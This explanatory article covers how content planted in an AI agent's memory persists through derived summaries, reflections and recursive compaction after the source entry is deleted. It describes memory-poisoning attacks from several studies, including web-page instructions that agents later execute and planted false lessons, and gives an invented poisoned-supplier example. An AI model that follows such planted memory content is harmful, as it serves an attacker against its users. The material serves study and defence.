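# How planted content spreads into an AI agent's summaries, reflections and other derived memories

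## How agents write new memories from old ones

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps. The model reads a request, calls tools such as a web browser or an email account, reads the results, and picks the next step. Many agents also keep an external memory, a store of text outside the model that lasts from one session to the next. Some of that text records what happened, and the rest consists of summaries of past sessions, facts about the user, lessons, and procedures that the model wrote. Because the model often reads older entries when it writes new ones, a sentence that entered the memory once can reappear months later in entries that no person wrote or approved.

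This becomes a security problem when somebody planted the sentence. Seeded content is text that an experimenter or attacker places in an agent's memory to influence its later behaviour. The source entry is the stored record where that text first appears. A user who spots the source entry can delete it, but by then the agent may have written a summary from it, and a general lesson from the summary.

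### Why the memory sits outside the model

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and in the agents discussed here the weights stay fixed afterwards. Such an agent has to keep what it learns in some other form, usually text. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe self-improvement as adaptation that occurs only through changes in the agent's stored experience and in how the agent uses it.

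The text then has to fit into the context window, which is everything the model can refer to while it produces one response. Windows have become large, and Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the company's current Claude models. Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026), in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, explain why few systems skip the memory and paste in the whole history every time. Models tend to lose information from the middle of a long context, and re-reading everything at each turn is slow and expensive. Facts also go stale. If a user lived in Berlin and has since moved to Lisbon, the system has to overwrite the old address, keep both with dates, or drop one. They add that systems with near-perfect scores on conversational recall can fall to 40–60% when a task requires them to use the same facts, though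 this is more a reason to improve memory than a reason to have it.

A more basic reason is that a bigger context window does not by itself carry anything over to the next session, as Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*. Long windows do not eliminate model-written text either. For very long conversations, Anthropic mainly recommends compaction, which replaces the earlier parts with an automatic summary.

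### Retrieving, acting and writing

The cycle has three steps, and Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark that follows planted instructions through agent memory, give a compact notation for it. Let $M_t$ stand for the contents of the memory after session $t$, with $M_0$ empty, and let $x_t$ be the user's request that opens session $t$. Before the agent starts, a retrieval procedure $R$ searches the memory left by the previous session:

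$$c_t = R(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The result $c_t$ is a handful of entries, which go into the context window next to the request. $R$ may be a simple search for the most similar texts or something more elaborate. The agent then acts. The full record of the session, written $\tau_t$, contains the request, every action, every result that came back from a tool, and the final response. When the session ends, an update procedure $U$ turns the old memory and this record into the new memory:

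$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

$U$ can stand for almost anything: extracting facts, summarising, merging duplicates, linking entries to one another.

Old memory affects new memory in two ways here, though the second formula makes only the first obvious. The model can rewrite old entries directly, because $M_{t-1}$ is an input to $U$. The session record also depends on old memory, because the agent acted with $c_t$ in its context. The full update is $M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t(x_t, R(M_{t-1}, x_t)))$, where $M_{t-1}$ appears twice. An entry that changes what the agent does in session 8 therefore changes the record of session 8, which the model uses to write new entries. Yang and colleagues remove the retrieved entries from the record before passing it to $U$, so that old text is not simply copied back in. The record still contains the agent's actions and answers, so old memory can still influence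 new entries through them.

A derived entry is one that a model wrote using earlier entries, and five kinds matter most. A summary condenses a stretch of conversation. In some systems, such as MemGPT, summaries are recursive, so each new one incorporates the one before. A reflection is a general conclusion that the model draws from several stored observations and stores alongside them, as in the Generative Agents architecture. An extracted fact is a short, self-contained statement that the model takes from a dialogue and reconciles with the facts already stored, as in the open-source memory layer Mem0. A linked note has keywords, tags, a description and connections to similar notes. In the A-MEM system, when the model adds a note, it also rewrites the descriptions and tags of the old notes that the new one connects to. A skill is a reusable procedure that the model derives from records of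 past tasks.

In A-MEM, planted content can get into a harmless entry that the agent wrote before the attack. A search limited to entries newer than the source entry would miss this older one.

Consolidation is the step in which a model rewrites stored or recent experience into shorter or more general entries. It is already a commercial feature. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and memory, looks for patterns and reorganises what it finds. According to Anthropic's technical description, *Dreams*, a dreaming job takes an existing memory store and between 1 and 100 session transcripts and produces a second store, in which the model has merged duplicates, replaced outdated entries and added new insights. The job leaves its inputs untouched, so a developer can inspect the result and discard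 it if the rewrite is bad. Afterwards, the same content may therefore be in a transcript, the old store and the new one.

In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) counted the derived memories written by a pipeline modelled on Mem0. They replayed five conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark of very long two-person dialogues, with a small open model (1.5 billion parameters) as the writer. For each session, the model received the dialogue and the three most similar memories it had written earlier, then produced a summary and up to eight facts. Over 128 sessions, it wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns of conversation, or about one for every three turns. On average, it had 25 earlier objects in its context when it wrote a derived memory. The count depends heavily on the set-up. On two of the conversations, the model wrote 300 derived memories when it worked session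 by session and 557 when it worked four turns at a time. Even a modest pipeline produces far more derived memories than a user would read through after a deletion.

### A lineage of six entries

The following example is invented. An agent orders supplies for a small office, and its memory holds six entries.

While reading a web page, the agent finds a planted statement that the office prefers a certain supplier, and stores it as a preference in entry A, the source entry. At the end of the week, the model writes B, a summary of the week's purchasing that includes the preference. Some weeks later, it writes C, a reflection on B: the office values steady relationships with its suppliers. When someone then asks for printer toner, the agent retrieves C and orders from the supplier named in the planted statement without comparing prices. The record of that session enters the memory as D. Entry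 E holds the date of a fire inspection, and entry F is a summary of a conversation about the coffee machine.

A lineage is the record, possibly incomplete, of which entries the agent used to write which others. Here it is a chain, A → B → C → D, with E and F outside the chain. B, C and D are descendants of A because they derive from it directly or through one another.

| Entry | Content | Written with the help of | After source-only deletion | After lineage deletion |
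|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | planted supplier preference | a web page | gone | gone |
| B | summary of the week's purchasing | A | still there | gone |
| C | reflection on supplier relationships | B | still there | gone |
| D | record of the toner order | C | still there | gone |
| E | date of the fire inspection | a user's message | still there | still there |
| F | summary about the coffee machine | a user's messages | still there | still there |

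Deleting only the source removes A but leaves B, C and D. The next time someone asks for paper, retrieval can still return any of these, and each biases the decision the same way. Consumer products behave like this too. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory that ChatGPT saved from it. To remove a piece of information, the user has to check the chats (including archived ones), saved memories, the memory summary, stored files and any connected apps. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, accordingly treats deletion as a cascade rather than a single operation.

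Lineage deletion removes A and every recorded descendant, leaving only E and F. If B had also drawn on E, because the inspection required a purchase, a careful system would instead rebuild B from E alone. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026), which tests what agents can still reveal after a deletion, does this for summaries. It retires every summary whose recorded sources include the deleted record, then rewrites it from the sources that survive.

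That definition depends on which parents are recorded for each new entry. Ameur and colleagues compare two rules for deciding what counts as a parent. The broad rule counts everything in the model's context when it writes the entry. The narrow rule counts only the three items in the context that most resemble the entry. The broad rule catches any influence that travelled through the context, but it also marks entries that the model saw and ignored. If F had been in the context while the model wrote C, deleting F would also delete C and D. The narrow rule preserves more of the memory but can miss a true parent.

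Entry D, the record of the toner order, may not contain a single word from C. In that case, only a log of what the agent retrieved during that session connects the two. Wang and colleagues keep such a log by attaching to each task record the identifiers of the stored lessons that were in the agent's context. They caution that this documents exposure but does not prove influence. Many systems have less information than this. *Always-On Agents* notes that an agent that consolidates its memories by lossy summarising has already destroyed the lineage that a cascading deletion would need to follow.

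### Four routes past a deletion

Planted content can influence later behaviour because the source entry is still in the store and the agent keeps retrieving it. This is direct persistence, and deleting only the source entry ends it. Propagation occurs when planted content appears in other entries. Yang and colleagues tell the two apart by comparing the memory before and after the session in which the planted text arrives. Entries that carry the text after that first write count as the original. If a later write creates a new carrier, or rewrites a harmless entry into one, that counts as propagation. A system may write several carriers in the first session, such as a fact and a summary. Their method counts all of these as persistence, although a user who deletes one of them still has the others.

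A memory entry can still influence an agent in four ways after the entry itself is gone. The simplest is through a verbatim copy in another memory. Ameur and colleagues inserted 35 secrets, such as a door code next to an invented name, into the LoCoMo conversations and let the model write its memories as usual. Fourteen of the secrets appeared word for word in a derived memory. A text search finds such copies if someone knows what to search for and checks every memory store.

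Paraphrases are harder to find than exact copies. In 22 cases in the same experiment, a derived memory mentioned the secret's topic, such as "door code", and in 8 of those no derived memory contained the exact digits or name. A memory that mentions a door code without its digits doesn't let anyone open the door, but an instruction or a preference loses little when it is reworded. Entry C, for example, favours the supplier without naming the supplier's products or repeating the planted line. Lin and colleagues also note that when a system turns a poisoned entry into a high-level lesson, the lesson may get higher priority in retrieval and look more authoritative than the original.

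Content can also survive in separate pieces that the agent can put back together. Saleh and colleagues built secret codes out of a region, a word and a number. They stored the three parts in different places, along with a public rule for joining them, and made sure that the complete code appeared nowhere. A single question then recovered the exact code in 62–99% of cases, depending on the test set and which of three open models they asked. When they left out the number, no model recovered a complete code. The test makes recovery easier by keeping every piece and supplying the rule, whereas the pieces that an ordinary summariser scatters would often be incomplete. Yang and colleagues have a category of "fragmented" traces, entries that preserve only part of a planted instruction, but an agent could put the instruction back together only if the other parts also survived somewhere.

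The fourth route is through new episodes that result from influenced behaviour, such as entry D. The agent acted under the influence of C, and the system recorded the action truthfully, without copying or rewording an earlier memory. The record now looks like evidence of how the office buys toner. In a later consolidation, the model could infer the supplier preference again from D and a few similar orders, even if A, B and C were all gone. Wang and colleagues use the term error reproduction for the corresponding loop, in which a stored lesson shapes a task record and the model extracts a new lesson with the same mistake from that record. Deleting the first lesson does not change the records that the agent produced while following it.

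The evidence for this last route is more indirect. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, agents generated lessons from their own task records and either kept them for later tasks or discarded them after a single use. Discarding worked better in all four settings tested. On simulated household tasks, one model succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded lessons and 26.7% when it kept them, while the gap for a stronger model was only 3.3 points. The study shows that storing inferred lessons can hurt performance. However, kept lessons can do damage both when agents reuse them directly and when they shape the records from which new lessons come, and the comparison does not separate these effects. The errors also came from the agents themselves, not from planted content. The loop from lessons to records to new lessons is a plausible mechanism, and the associations the study found between earlier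 and later lessons are consistent with it.

### Measuring what is left

Residual influence is the share of the seeded content's behavioural effect that remains after a deletion. Computing it requires a yes-or-no test for the seeded behaviour in a session, such as "the agent ordered from the planted supplier". Let $B$ be the rate at which test sessions meet that condition. $B$ is measured in three groups of otherwise identical agents. The first group received the seeded content and kept it, the second received it and then underwent a deletion, and the third, the clean group, never received it.

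$$\text{residual influence} = \frac{B_{\text{deleted}} - B_{\text{clean}}}{B_{\text{kept}} - B_{\text{clean}}}$$

Residual influence is 0 if the deletion returned behaviour to that of agents that never saw the content, and 1 if it changed nothing. In a hypothetical example, agents order from the planted supplier in 50% of sessions when the content stays in place, 20% after source-only deletion, and 5% when nothing was planted. The residual influence is then (20 − 5) / (50 − 5) = 15/45, or one third.

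The clean group is necessary because agents sometimes show the seeded behaviour for ordinary reasons. For example, the supplier may be the cheapest for some orders. Without the 5%, the result would be 20/50, or 40%, and sales that the supplier would have made anyway would be counted against the deletion.

Without the group that kept the content, there is no way to tell whether 15 percentage points of excess behaviour is a lot. Those 15 points would be one sixth of the original effect if that group had reached 95%, but all of it if the group had reached only 20%, in which case the deletion would have achieved nothing. Saleh and colleagues compare agents that saw a secret and lost the source record with agents that never saw it. This is enough to trace a disclosure back to the exposure, but they state that the difference cannot be used to estimate the fraction that survived deletion, because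 they have no group that kept the record.

The kept group also has to go through the same later sessions as the other two, since newer entries can reduce the influence of planted text even when nothing is deleted. The ratio is noisier than the rates used to calculate it. With 100 independent test sessions per group, the one third in the example has a 95% interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.53. If the seeded content barely changed behaviour, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio has little meaning, so any report of the ratio should include the three rates.

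## Reflections in the Generative Agents architecture

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) populated a small simulated town with 25 characters, each run by a large language model, and ran it for two days of game time. To keep the characters believable for that long, they gave each one a memory to which the model periodically adds reflections, general conclusions from what it has already stored. Although the project was about simulating people rather than security, it is the natural first case because the researchers documented each step by which a stored sentence can become part of a character's idea of itself.

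### The memory stream

Each character has a memory stream, a list of records in plain English. Each record holds a description and the times when the system created and last retrieved the record. Most records are observations, such as that the refrigerator is empty or that Maria Lopez is studying for a chemistry test.

The researchers planted content in these streams for harmless reasons. They wrote a short biography of each character, split it at the semicolons and stored each phrase as a starting memory. One character, Isabella Rodriguez, began with the intention of throwing a Valentine's Day party. Two days later, 13 of the 25 characters knew about the party, and the researchers found the conversations in which the other 12 had heard of it. Five of those 12 came. The researchers therefore measured the spread of planted content, but it spread by conversation from one character's memory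 to another's, and they did not delete the original intention.

When the system creates a record, it asks the model to rate the event from 1 (purely mundane) to 10 (extremely poignant). Cleaning up a room received a 2, and asking a crush out on a date received an 8. This importance rating is one of three quantities that decide which records the model gets to read later:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{recency}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{importance}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{relevance}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

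Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the system last retrieved the record, so it halves about every 138 hours, or nearly six days. Relevance is the similarity between the embeddings of the record and the current query. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The system rescales all three quantities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up with every weight $\alpha$ set to 1. It then puts the highest-scoring records into the model's context until the context is full. According to Sheverev and colleagues, most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

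Recency counts from the last retrieval, not from the event, so a record that the agent keeps using never gets old.

### How the model writes a reflection

The system adds up the importance ratings of the latest events and starts a round of reflection when the sum passes 150, which takes 16 events rated 10 or 76 events rated 2. In practice, the characters reflected two or three times a day.

In each round, the model reads the 100 most recent records and proposes the three most important questions that can be answered from them. For Klaus Mueller, a student in the town, the questions included what topic he is passionate about and what his relationship with Maria Lopez is. The system then uses each question to search the whole stream, including earlier reflections. The model receives the results as a numbered list and writes five insights, citing the numbers of the statements that support each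 one. The system stores each insight as a new record in the stream, with pointers to the cited records.

Klaus's list included the statements that he is writing a research paper, that he enjoys reading a book on gentrification, and that he is talking with Ayesha Khan about exercising. From this list, the model generated the conclusion that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, citing statements 1, 2, 8 and 15. Statement 2, about enjoying the book, was itself a reflection from an earlier round. Over several rounds, this process produces what Park and colleagues call a reflection tree, with observations as its leaves and more abstract conclusions higher up. The top of Klaus's tree is the idea that he is highly dedicated to his research.

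Reflections change what the characters choose. Klaus was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with. With only observations, he picked his dorm neighbour Wolfgang, because he ran into Wolfgang most often. With reflections, he picked Maria, who shares his interest in research. The researchers also asked 100 people to rank interview answers by believability. The full design scored 29.89 on a skill scale from competitive gaming, and the version without reflections scored 26.88.

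That comparison is the paper's closest equivalent to a deletion experiment, though it is the reverse of source-only deletion. The researchers hid the reflections from characters that had already had access to them for two days, but kept the observations, including those of anything the reflections had led the characters to do. Park and colleagues note that the measured difference is therefore probably too small.

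### A planted remark and what it leaves behind

In an invented continuation of Klaus's story, a visitor tells him that the Harlow archive is the only trustworthy source on gentrification, and the system stores the remark as an observation. That evening, the model generates a question about Klaus's passions, retrieves the remark along with the research paper, and writes that Klaus relies on the Harlow archive for his research, citing both records. A day later, the model writes that Klaus is a careful researcher who distrusts second-hand sources, citing this reflection and an observation from the library.

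The next morning, the system plans Klaus's day. In the published design, the model receives a summary of the character and of the previous day, writes an agenda of five to eight parts, and divides it first into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The system also stores the plan in the memory stream. In one of the paper's examples, Klaus reads and takes notes at his desk for 180 minutes from 9 am. In the invented version, he spends that time on the archive's publications instead of the library's books, and the system accurately records that he did.

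If somebody now deletes the visitor's remark, both reflections stay in the stream, along with the plan and the observations of Klaus reading. The reflection about the archive loses one of its two pointers, but the other leads to the research paper, which is real, so the reflection still seems to have support. Park and colleagues describe no step that withdraws a reflection when its evidence disappears.

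Another round of reflection could hide the gap. If the model inferred the preference again from the observations of Klaus at work, every citation would lead to an existing record, and a search for broken pointers would find none.

In a milder case from the actual simulation, other characters kept suggesting ideas for Isabella's party, such as a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely refused. Over time their interests shaped hers, until she told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that the model's training had made the characters too cooperative. They do not establish whether the change in her interests passed through her reflections.

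### When the reflection outranks its source

Whether a leftover reflection matters depends on how often the system retrieves it. The following numbers are made up for illustration.

Suppose the model rated the visitor's remark 3 for importance, and the agent last retrieved it 48 hours ago to write the reflection about the archive. The model rated that reflection 7 because it describes who Klaus is, and the agent retrieved it two hours ago while planning. Somebody now asks Klaus what the visitor said about the archive, which is the question most likely to retrieve the original remark.

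The rescaling step compares each record with the rest of the pool. A function in Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, part of a library for simulations with language-model agents, mirrors the original code by subtracting the lowest value in the pool and dividing by the range. Suppose the other records range from 0 to 96 hours since the last retrieval and from 1 to 9 in importance. Suppose also that similarities to the question range from 0.20 to 0.80, with the remark at 0.80, the reflection at 0.62 and every other record at 0.62 or below.

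| Record | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor's remark | 0.44 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| Reflection about the archive | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 2.42 |
| The same reflection after deletion of the remark | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 2.72 |

The reflection ranks higher even when the question is about the remark. It scores 0.53 more on recency and 0.50 more on importance, a total lead of 1.03. Relevance scores can differ by at most 1, so no question would reverse the order while those values hold.

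A dramatic event is more likely to outscore its reflection. If the model had rated the remark 8 and the reflection 5, and the question had come right after the round of reflection, the remark would have scored 0.38 higher on importance, 0.30 higher on relevance, and the same on recency. A reflection is most likely to outscore its source when the source was a dull event, the reflection sounds significant, and the agent has used the reflection since.

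The last row of the table shows that, because of the rescaling, deleting the remark makes the reflection derived from it easier to retrieve. The remark had the highest similarity in the pool. Once it is gone, the reflection takes its place at 1.00 and gains 0.30 points, more than any other remaining record. This doesn't matter in a short stream, where everything fits into the context, but the characters' streams were far too long for that.

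### What the pointers miss

The pointers do make part of a clean-up easy. A program could start from the visitor's remark and look up every reflection that cites it, then every reflection that cites one of those. It would find both of Klaus's invented reflections.

Tracing the pointers would miss influence that the model did not cite. The model receives a whole list of statements and cites a few, but any of the others may have affected the wording. The broad rule for parents would catch them, but the pointers include only what the model cites. Park and colleagues report no test of whether these citations match what actually influenced an insight. The pointers also miss influence on the questions, which the model generates from the 100 recent records and which determine what the system retrieves. The visitor's remark could prompt a question about which sources Klaus trusts and then go uncited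 in the final insight.

The paper describes pointers only for reflections; plans and the things characters say to each other have none. When Isabella invited a customer to the party, the customer's stream gained an observation of the conversation, with no link back to the starting memory in Isabella's stream. The researchers could reconstruct how the invitation spread because they knew what to look for and searched every stream for it.

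Some later versions of the design did not keep the pointers. An early re-implementation in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, prompts the model for the same citations but never turns them into links. A stored insight may still end with "because of 1, 5, 3", but those numbers are positions in a temporary list that the program has since discarded. A comment in the code marks parsing these connections as still to do.

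*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, treats self-reinforcing error as the central risk of reflective memory and lists mandatory citations as one way to reduce it. Citations can expose an insight that has no basis in the record. They help less against planted content, because that content is in the record and the model may cite it correctly.

### Reflexion

In *Reflexion* (2023), Shinn, Berman and colleagues used self-written text for a different purpose, to help an agent do better after failing a task. An evaluator scores each attempt. If the attempt failed, a model writes a short critique of what went wrong, which goes straight into the prompt for the next attempt without any search or importance rating. The agent keeps at most three critiques, or one for programming tasks, to keep the prompt from getting too long. Agents using this method completed 130 of 134 household tasks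 in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent with the same three-entry limit.

Reflexion routinely removes the source. The record of an attempt serves only as short-term memory, and the agent carries the critique into the next attempt. If planted text from a web page affects that next attempt without the agent reading the page again, it does so through the critique, which is a derived entry.

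A critique's influence can also remain after the critique is removed. The model reads the stored critiques when it writes a new one, so the first may shape the second and third before the fourth pushes it out. Shinn and colleagues don't describe any pointers linking the critiques.

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined how long a false critique can last when nobody has planted anything. They analysed existing ALFWorld logs from agents running on gpt-3.5-turbo. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed at least one critique, half or more of the later critiques were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 critiques from those 16 tasks mentioned the object its task was about, although the simulation restated the task at the start of every attempt. For example, one agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its critiques were about a tomato and a microwave.

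The researchers reran the 16 tasks, wiping the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent solved two on the first attempt, after needing seven and eight attempts in the original runs. It failed the other 14 within the limit of ten attempts, so a bad memory was not the only obstacle for most tasks. Two tasks are weak evidence, and a later model, gpt-4o-mini, named the right object every time. Still, the mug case shows that an agent can follow its own earlier text over a correct instruction in the same prompt, and a planted lesson would rely on the same behavior.

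### Experiments that plant content in reflecting agents

Park and colleagues named "memory hacking" as a risk for others to test. In memory hacking, a conversation convinces an agent of an event that never happened. Two experiments from 2026 give direct evidence of how reflection affects planted content, and their results initially seem to conflict.

In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) acted as ordinary users with no direct access to the agent's memory. They gave an agent ten cases whose lessons held in the situation described but not in general, and let the agent reflect on them. An agent running on GPT-4o then answered 350 school maths problems, 350 medical exam questions and 114 requests that required tools. A second model judged that the reflection contained the intended false generalisation in 77% of the maths evaluations, 68% of the medical evaluations and 85% of the tool evaluations.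 The attack caused a new wrong answer or needless extra steps in 59% of the maths problems, 52% of the medical questions and 72% of the tool requests.

When the researchers showed the agent the same cases without letting it summarise them, the rates fell to 47%, 34% and 65%. Reflection therefore made the planted cases more harmful, by 7 to 18 percentage points. The rate for tool requests was still 72% after 50 more ordinary queries. The attack worked best when the agent reflected only on planted cases. When the researchers mixed in normal cases, a small share of planted ones had little effect.

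In *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, reflection made agents less likely to carry out planted instructions. The agents, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, read the instructions on web pages during ordinary tasks and later received unrelated requests. When memory stored the raw history, the agents carried out the planted instruction about 77% of the time. The rate dropped to about 12% when they stored reflections instead, and to between 3% and 15% with another method that condenses experience into reusable lessons. The researchers conclude that rewriting sometimes discards the instruction as noise. They do not regard this as a defence, since even 15% is a high rate when the planted behaviour is running an attacker's command.

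The kind of content probably explains much of the difference. The web pages contained instructions unrelated to the task, which are of little use in a summary of what the model learned. The cases in *OEP* already looked like experience to learn from, so the reflection step processed them as usual. This would mean that reflection filters out planted commands fairly well but planted lessons badly. The studies also differ in models, tasks and measures of success, so this explanation remains an interpretation.

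*MemPoison* (2026) tests whether a planted entry survives later rewriting. After planting the entry, the researchers ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue while the memory system consolidated, updated or forgot its contents. The attack's success rate stayed high throughout. Consolidation did damage other memories, producing summaries that merged or invented details, which lowered the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions from 0.93 to 0.81.

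None of these experiments deletes the source and then measures the remaining effect of the reflection. *OEP* comes closest. Its published test prompt gives the agent the distilled lesson without the ten cases behind it, so the lesson evidently works on its own. But Wang, Lou and colleagues did not test an agent that had both the cases and the lesson, so their results do not show how much of the combined effect remains without the cases. *Zombie Agents* includes a memory that keeps only recent text. The planted instruction survived there long after the original page should have dropped out, because the agent kept bringing the same text back in. No reflection was involved. *OEP* could have measured the remaining effect by testing the agent with both the cases and the lesson in memory, then deleting the cases and testing it again.

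## Recursive summaries in MemGPT

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) replaces old messages in the context window with a summary, whereas Generative Agents keeps each reflection in the memory stream alongside the observations it came from. Whenever the window fills up, the model combines the existing summary with the messages about to be removed and overwrites the old summary with the result. Planted text can therefore stay in the summary after its original message has left the window, as long as each rewrite keeps it.

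### Where MemGPT keeps text

The original GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, which the MemGPT researchers estimated could hold 140 chat messages. To get around this limit, they borrowed paging from operating systems. Paging lets a computer run programs that need more working memory than it has by moving data to the disk and fetching it back when a program needs it. MemGPT similarly moves text between the context window and outside storage, and the model controls many of the moves by calling functions.

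The context window has three parts. The system instructions are fixed text that explains the memory and its functions. The working context is a size-limited block of key facts about the user and the character the agent plays, and the model can change it only by calling a function. The message queue holds the recent conversation, including function calls and their results, so a sentence planted on a web page would enter here. The first item in the queue is a summary of all the messages that have already left it.

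MemGPT has two databases outside the context window. Recall storage holds the messages themselves, and archival storage holds texts of any length that the model chose to save. When the model finds an old message in recall storage, MemGPT adds it to the back of the queue, which puts it in context again.

### What happens when the window fills up

With the paper's example settings, when a window of 8,192 tokens is 70% full (about 5,700 tokens), a program called the queue manager inserts a warning that messages will soon leave the window. The planted sentence may still be in the window at this point, and the model can copy it, or anything else that looks important, to the working context or archival storage.

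At 100%, the queue manager evicts messages amounting to about half the window. That is roughly 4,100 tokens, or 80 messages of average length. The model then writes a new summary from the old summary and the evicted messages. If $s_k$ is the summary after the $k$-th eviction and $E_{k+1}$ is the next batch of evicted messages, then

$$s_{k+1} = f(s_k, E_{k+1})$$

where $f$ is the model's rewrite. Starting from an empty summary $s_0$, three evictions give

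$$s_3 = f(f(f(s_0, E_1), E_2), E_3)$$

A message in $E_1$ is an input to the first rewrite only. Anything it contributes to $s_3$ gets there through $s_1$ and $s_2$.

Building each summary on the previous one is now common. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) lists Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor among the agents that do it. Letta, the successor to MemGPT, has gentler default settings. According to its documentation page *Compaction (summarization)*, it summarises about the oldest 30% of messages and limits the summary to 50,000 characters. It also uses a small model, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini, to write the summary, so the model that selects what to keep may not be the one that acts on the summary.

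### Deleting the message but not the summary

Suppose the office agent from the earlier example runs on MemGPT and reads the web page with the planted supplier preference. Somebody then deletes the stored message after the first eviction.

| Event | Message queue | Recall storage | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the page | planted text | planted text | nothing yet |
| First eviction | gone | planted text | supplier preference |
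| Somebody deletes the message | gone | gone | supplier preference |
| Second eviction | gone | gone | supplier preference, if the rewrite keeps it |

The deletion leaves the summary unchanged because recall storage is not an input to $f$. At the second eviction, the model reads $s_1$, where the preference appears as background about the office, and nothing in the model's input shows that the source message was deleted. This is source-only deletion, and each version of the summary is a descendant of the deleted message.

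Under the broad rule for parents, every summary descends from every message evicted before it. Lineage deletion therefore requires redoing every summary written since the planted message was evicted from the queue. This is possible in principle because MemGPT keeps the evicted messages, but a rebuilt summary could pick up the preference again from later replies and orders based on it.

Notes in the working context are different because $f$ never rewrites them. If the agent saved "the office prefers this supplier" there when the warning came, the note appears word for word in every later prompt until someone edits it, though the block's limited size means that the model will eventually have to make room. The equivalent in Letta is a memory block. Letta's *Introduction to Stateful Agents* explains that developers can attach one block to several agents at once, which would put a single planted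 note in the context of all of them.

### A simple survival model

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose each rewrite keeps a given item with probability 0.9, independently of the rewrites before it. The chance that the item is still in the summary after ten rewrites is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Half of all such items would be gone after about seven rewrites. With 80 messages per eviction, ten rewrites cover some 800 messages.

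Repeating the planted text once can greatly increase its chance of survival. Suppose the agent reads the same web page again, and the text is among the messages of the sixth eviction. The input to the sixth rewrite then includes the item, even if an earlier rewrite dropped it. The item now has to survive only five rewrites, so its chance of being in the tenth summary rises to $0.9^5$, or 59%. A search of recall storage that brings the old message back into the queue has the same effect, as long as nobody has deleted the message.

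The agent's own replies can also restate an item, but this helps less once the summary has lost it, because the agent no longer sees it. Restating an item that is still in the summary helps if repetition makes the model more likely to keep it. If the copy in the old summary and the copy in the new messages each had an independent 90% chance of surviving a rewrite, at least one would survive 99% of the time. An item that the agent mentioned before every rewrite would then have a 90% chance of lasting through ten.

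Once an agent saves the item to the working context, the item no longer has to survive rewrites of the summary. If one agent in five saved it at the first warning and never edited the note, 48% of agents would still have the item somewhere in context after ten rewrites. After fifty, about 20% would still have it, nearly all of them only in the saved note, because the chance of the item surviving fifty rewrites of the summary is half a percent.

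The constant 0.9 is the weakest assumption, and one experiment suggests that the first summary loses much more than later ones. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) summarised ten long software-development conversations to a sixth of their length, added about 60,000 tokens of new conversation, and repeated this three times. They asked a small open model 1,146 questions about the original conversations. It answered 90.1% correctly with the full text, 43.2% after the first summary, 36.8% after the third, and 11.8% with no context.

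With that floor subtracted, as in the formula for residual influence, the first summary preserved about 40% of what the conversation had contributed, and the next two each preserved about 89% of what was left. A value near 0.9 is therefore plausible for later rewrites but much too high for the first. Ten rewrites on this pattern would leave roughly 15%, instead of the 35% that a constant 0.9 would give.

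Those percentages may count both facts that were gone from the long prompt and facts that were still there but that the small model overlooked. They could also be biased in the other direction, because the model that generated the new conversations could see the summary and may have repeated facts the summary had kept.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) reports a similar loss under repeated summarising. An agent that read a long document in pieces and kept overwriting its summary recalled between 33% and 56% of twelve facts at the end, and it did worst when it summarised most often. When the agent could retrieve the original text, recall was about 95%. A MemGPT agent can draw on either its summary or the original messages, so deleting a planted message from recall storage does remove the more reliable source.

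### Notes and summaries that lose facts

Two larger studies from 2026 show how rewriting destroys content nobody tried to remove. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can recall facts from a user's first few sessions many sessions later. Each simulated user had 50 sessions with the agent, about 122,000 tokens in total, and stated all the test facts in the first eight. The researchers asked about these facts at ten points between sessions 8 and 50 and scored the answers against a key.

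Two of their ten memory systems resemble parts of MemGPT. One rewrites a single summary after every session and limits it to 2% of the history's length. The other is a notebook in which the model adds, edits and deletes notes, much like MemGPT's working context. The table gives the share of facts no longer in memory after session 50, averaged over 18 simulated histories (fewer for Claude Haiku 4.5).

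| Model that writes the memory | Rewritten summary | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 56% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60% | 1% |

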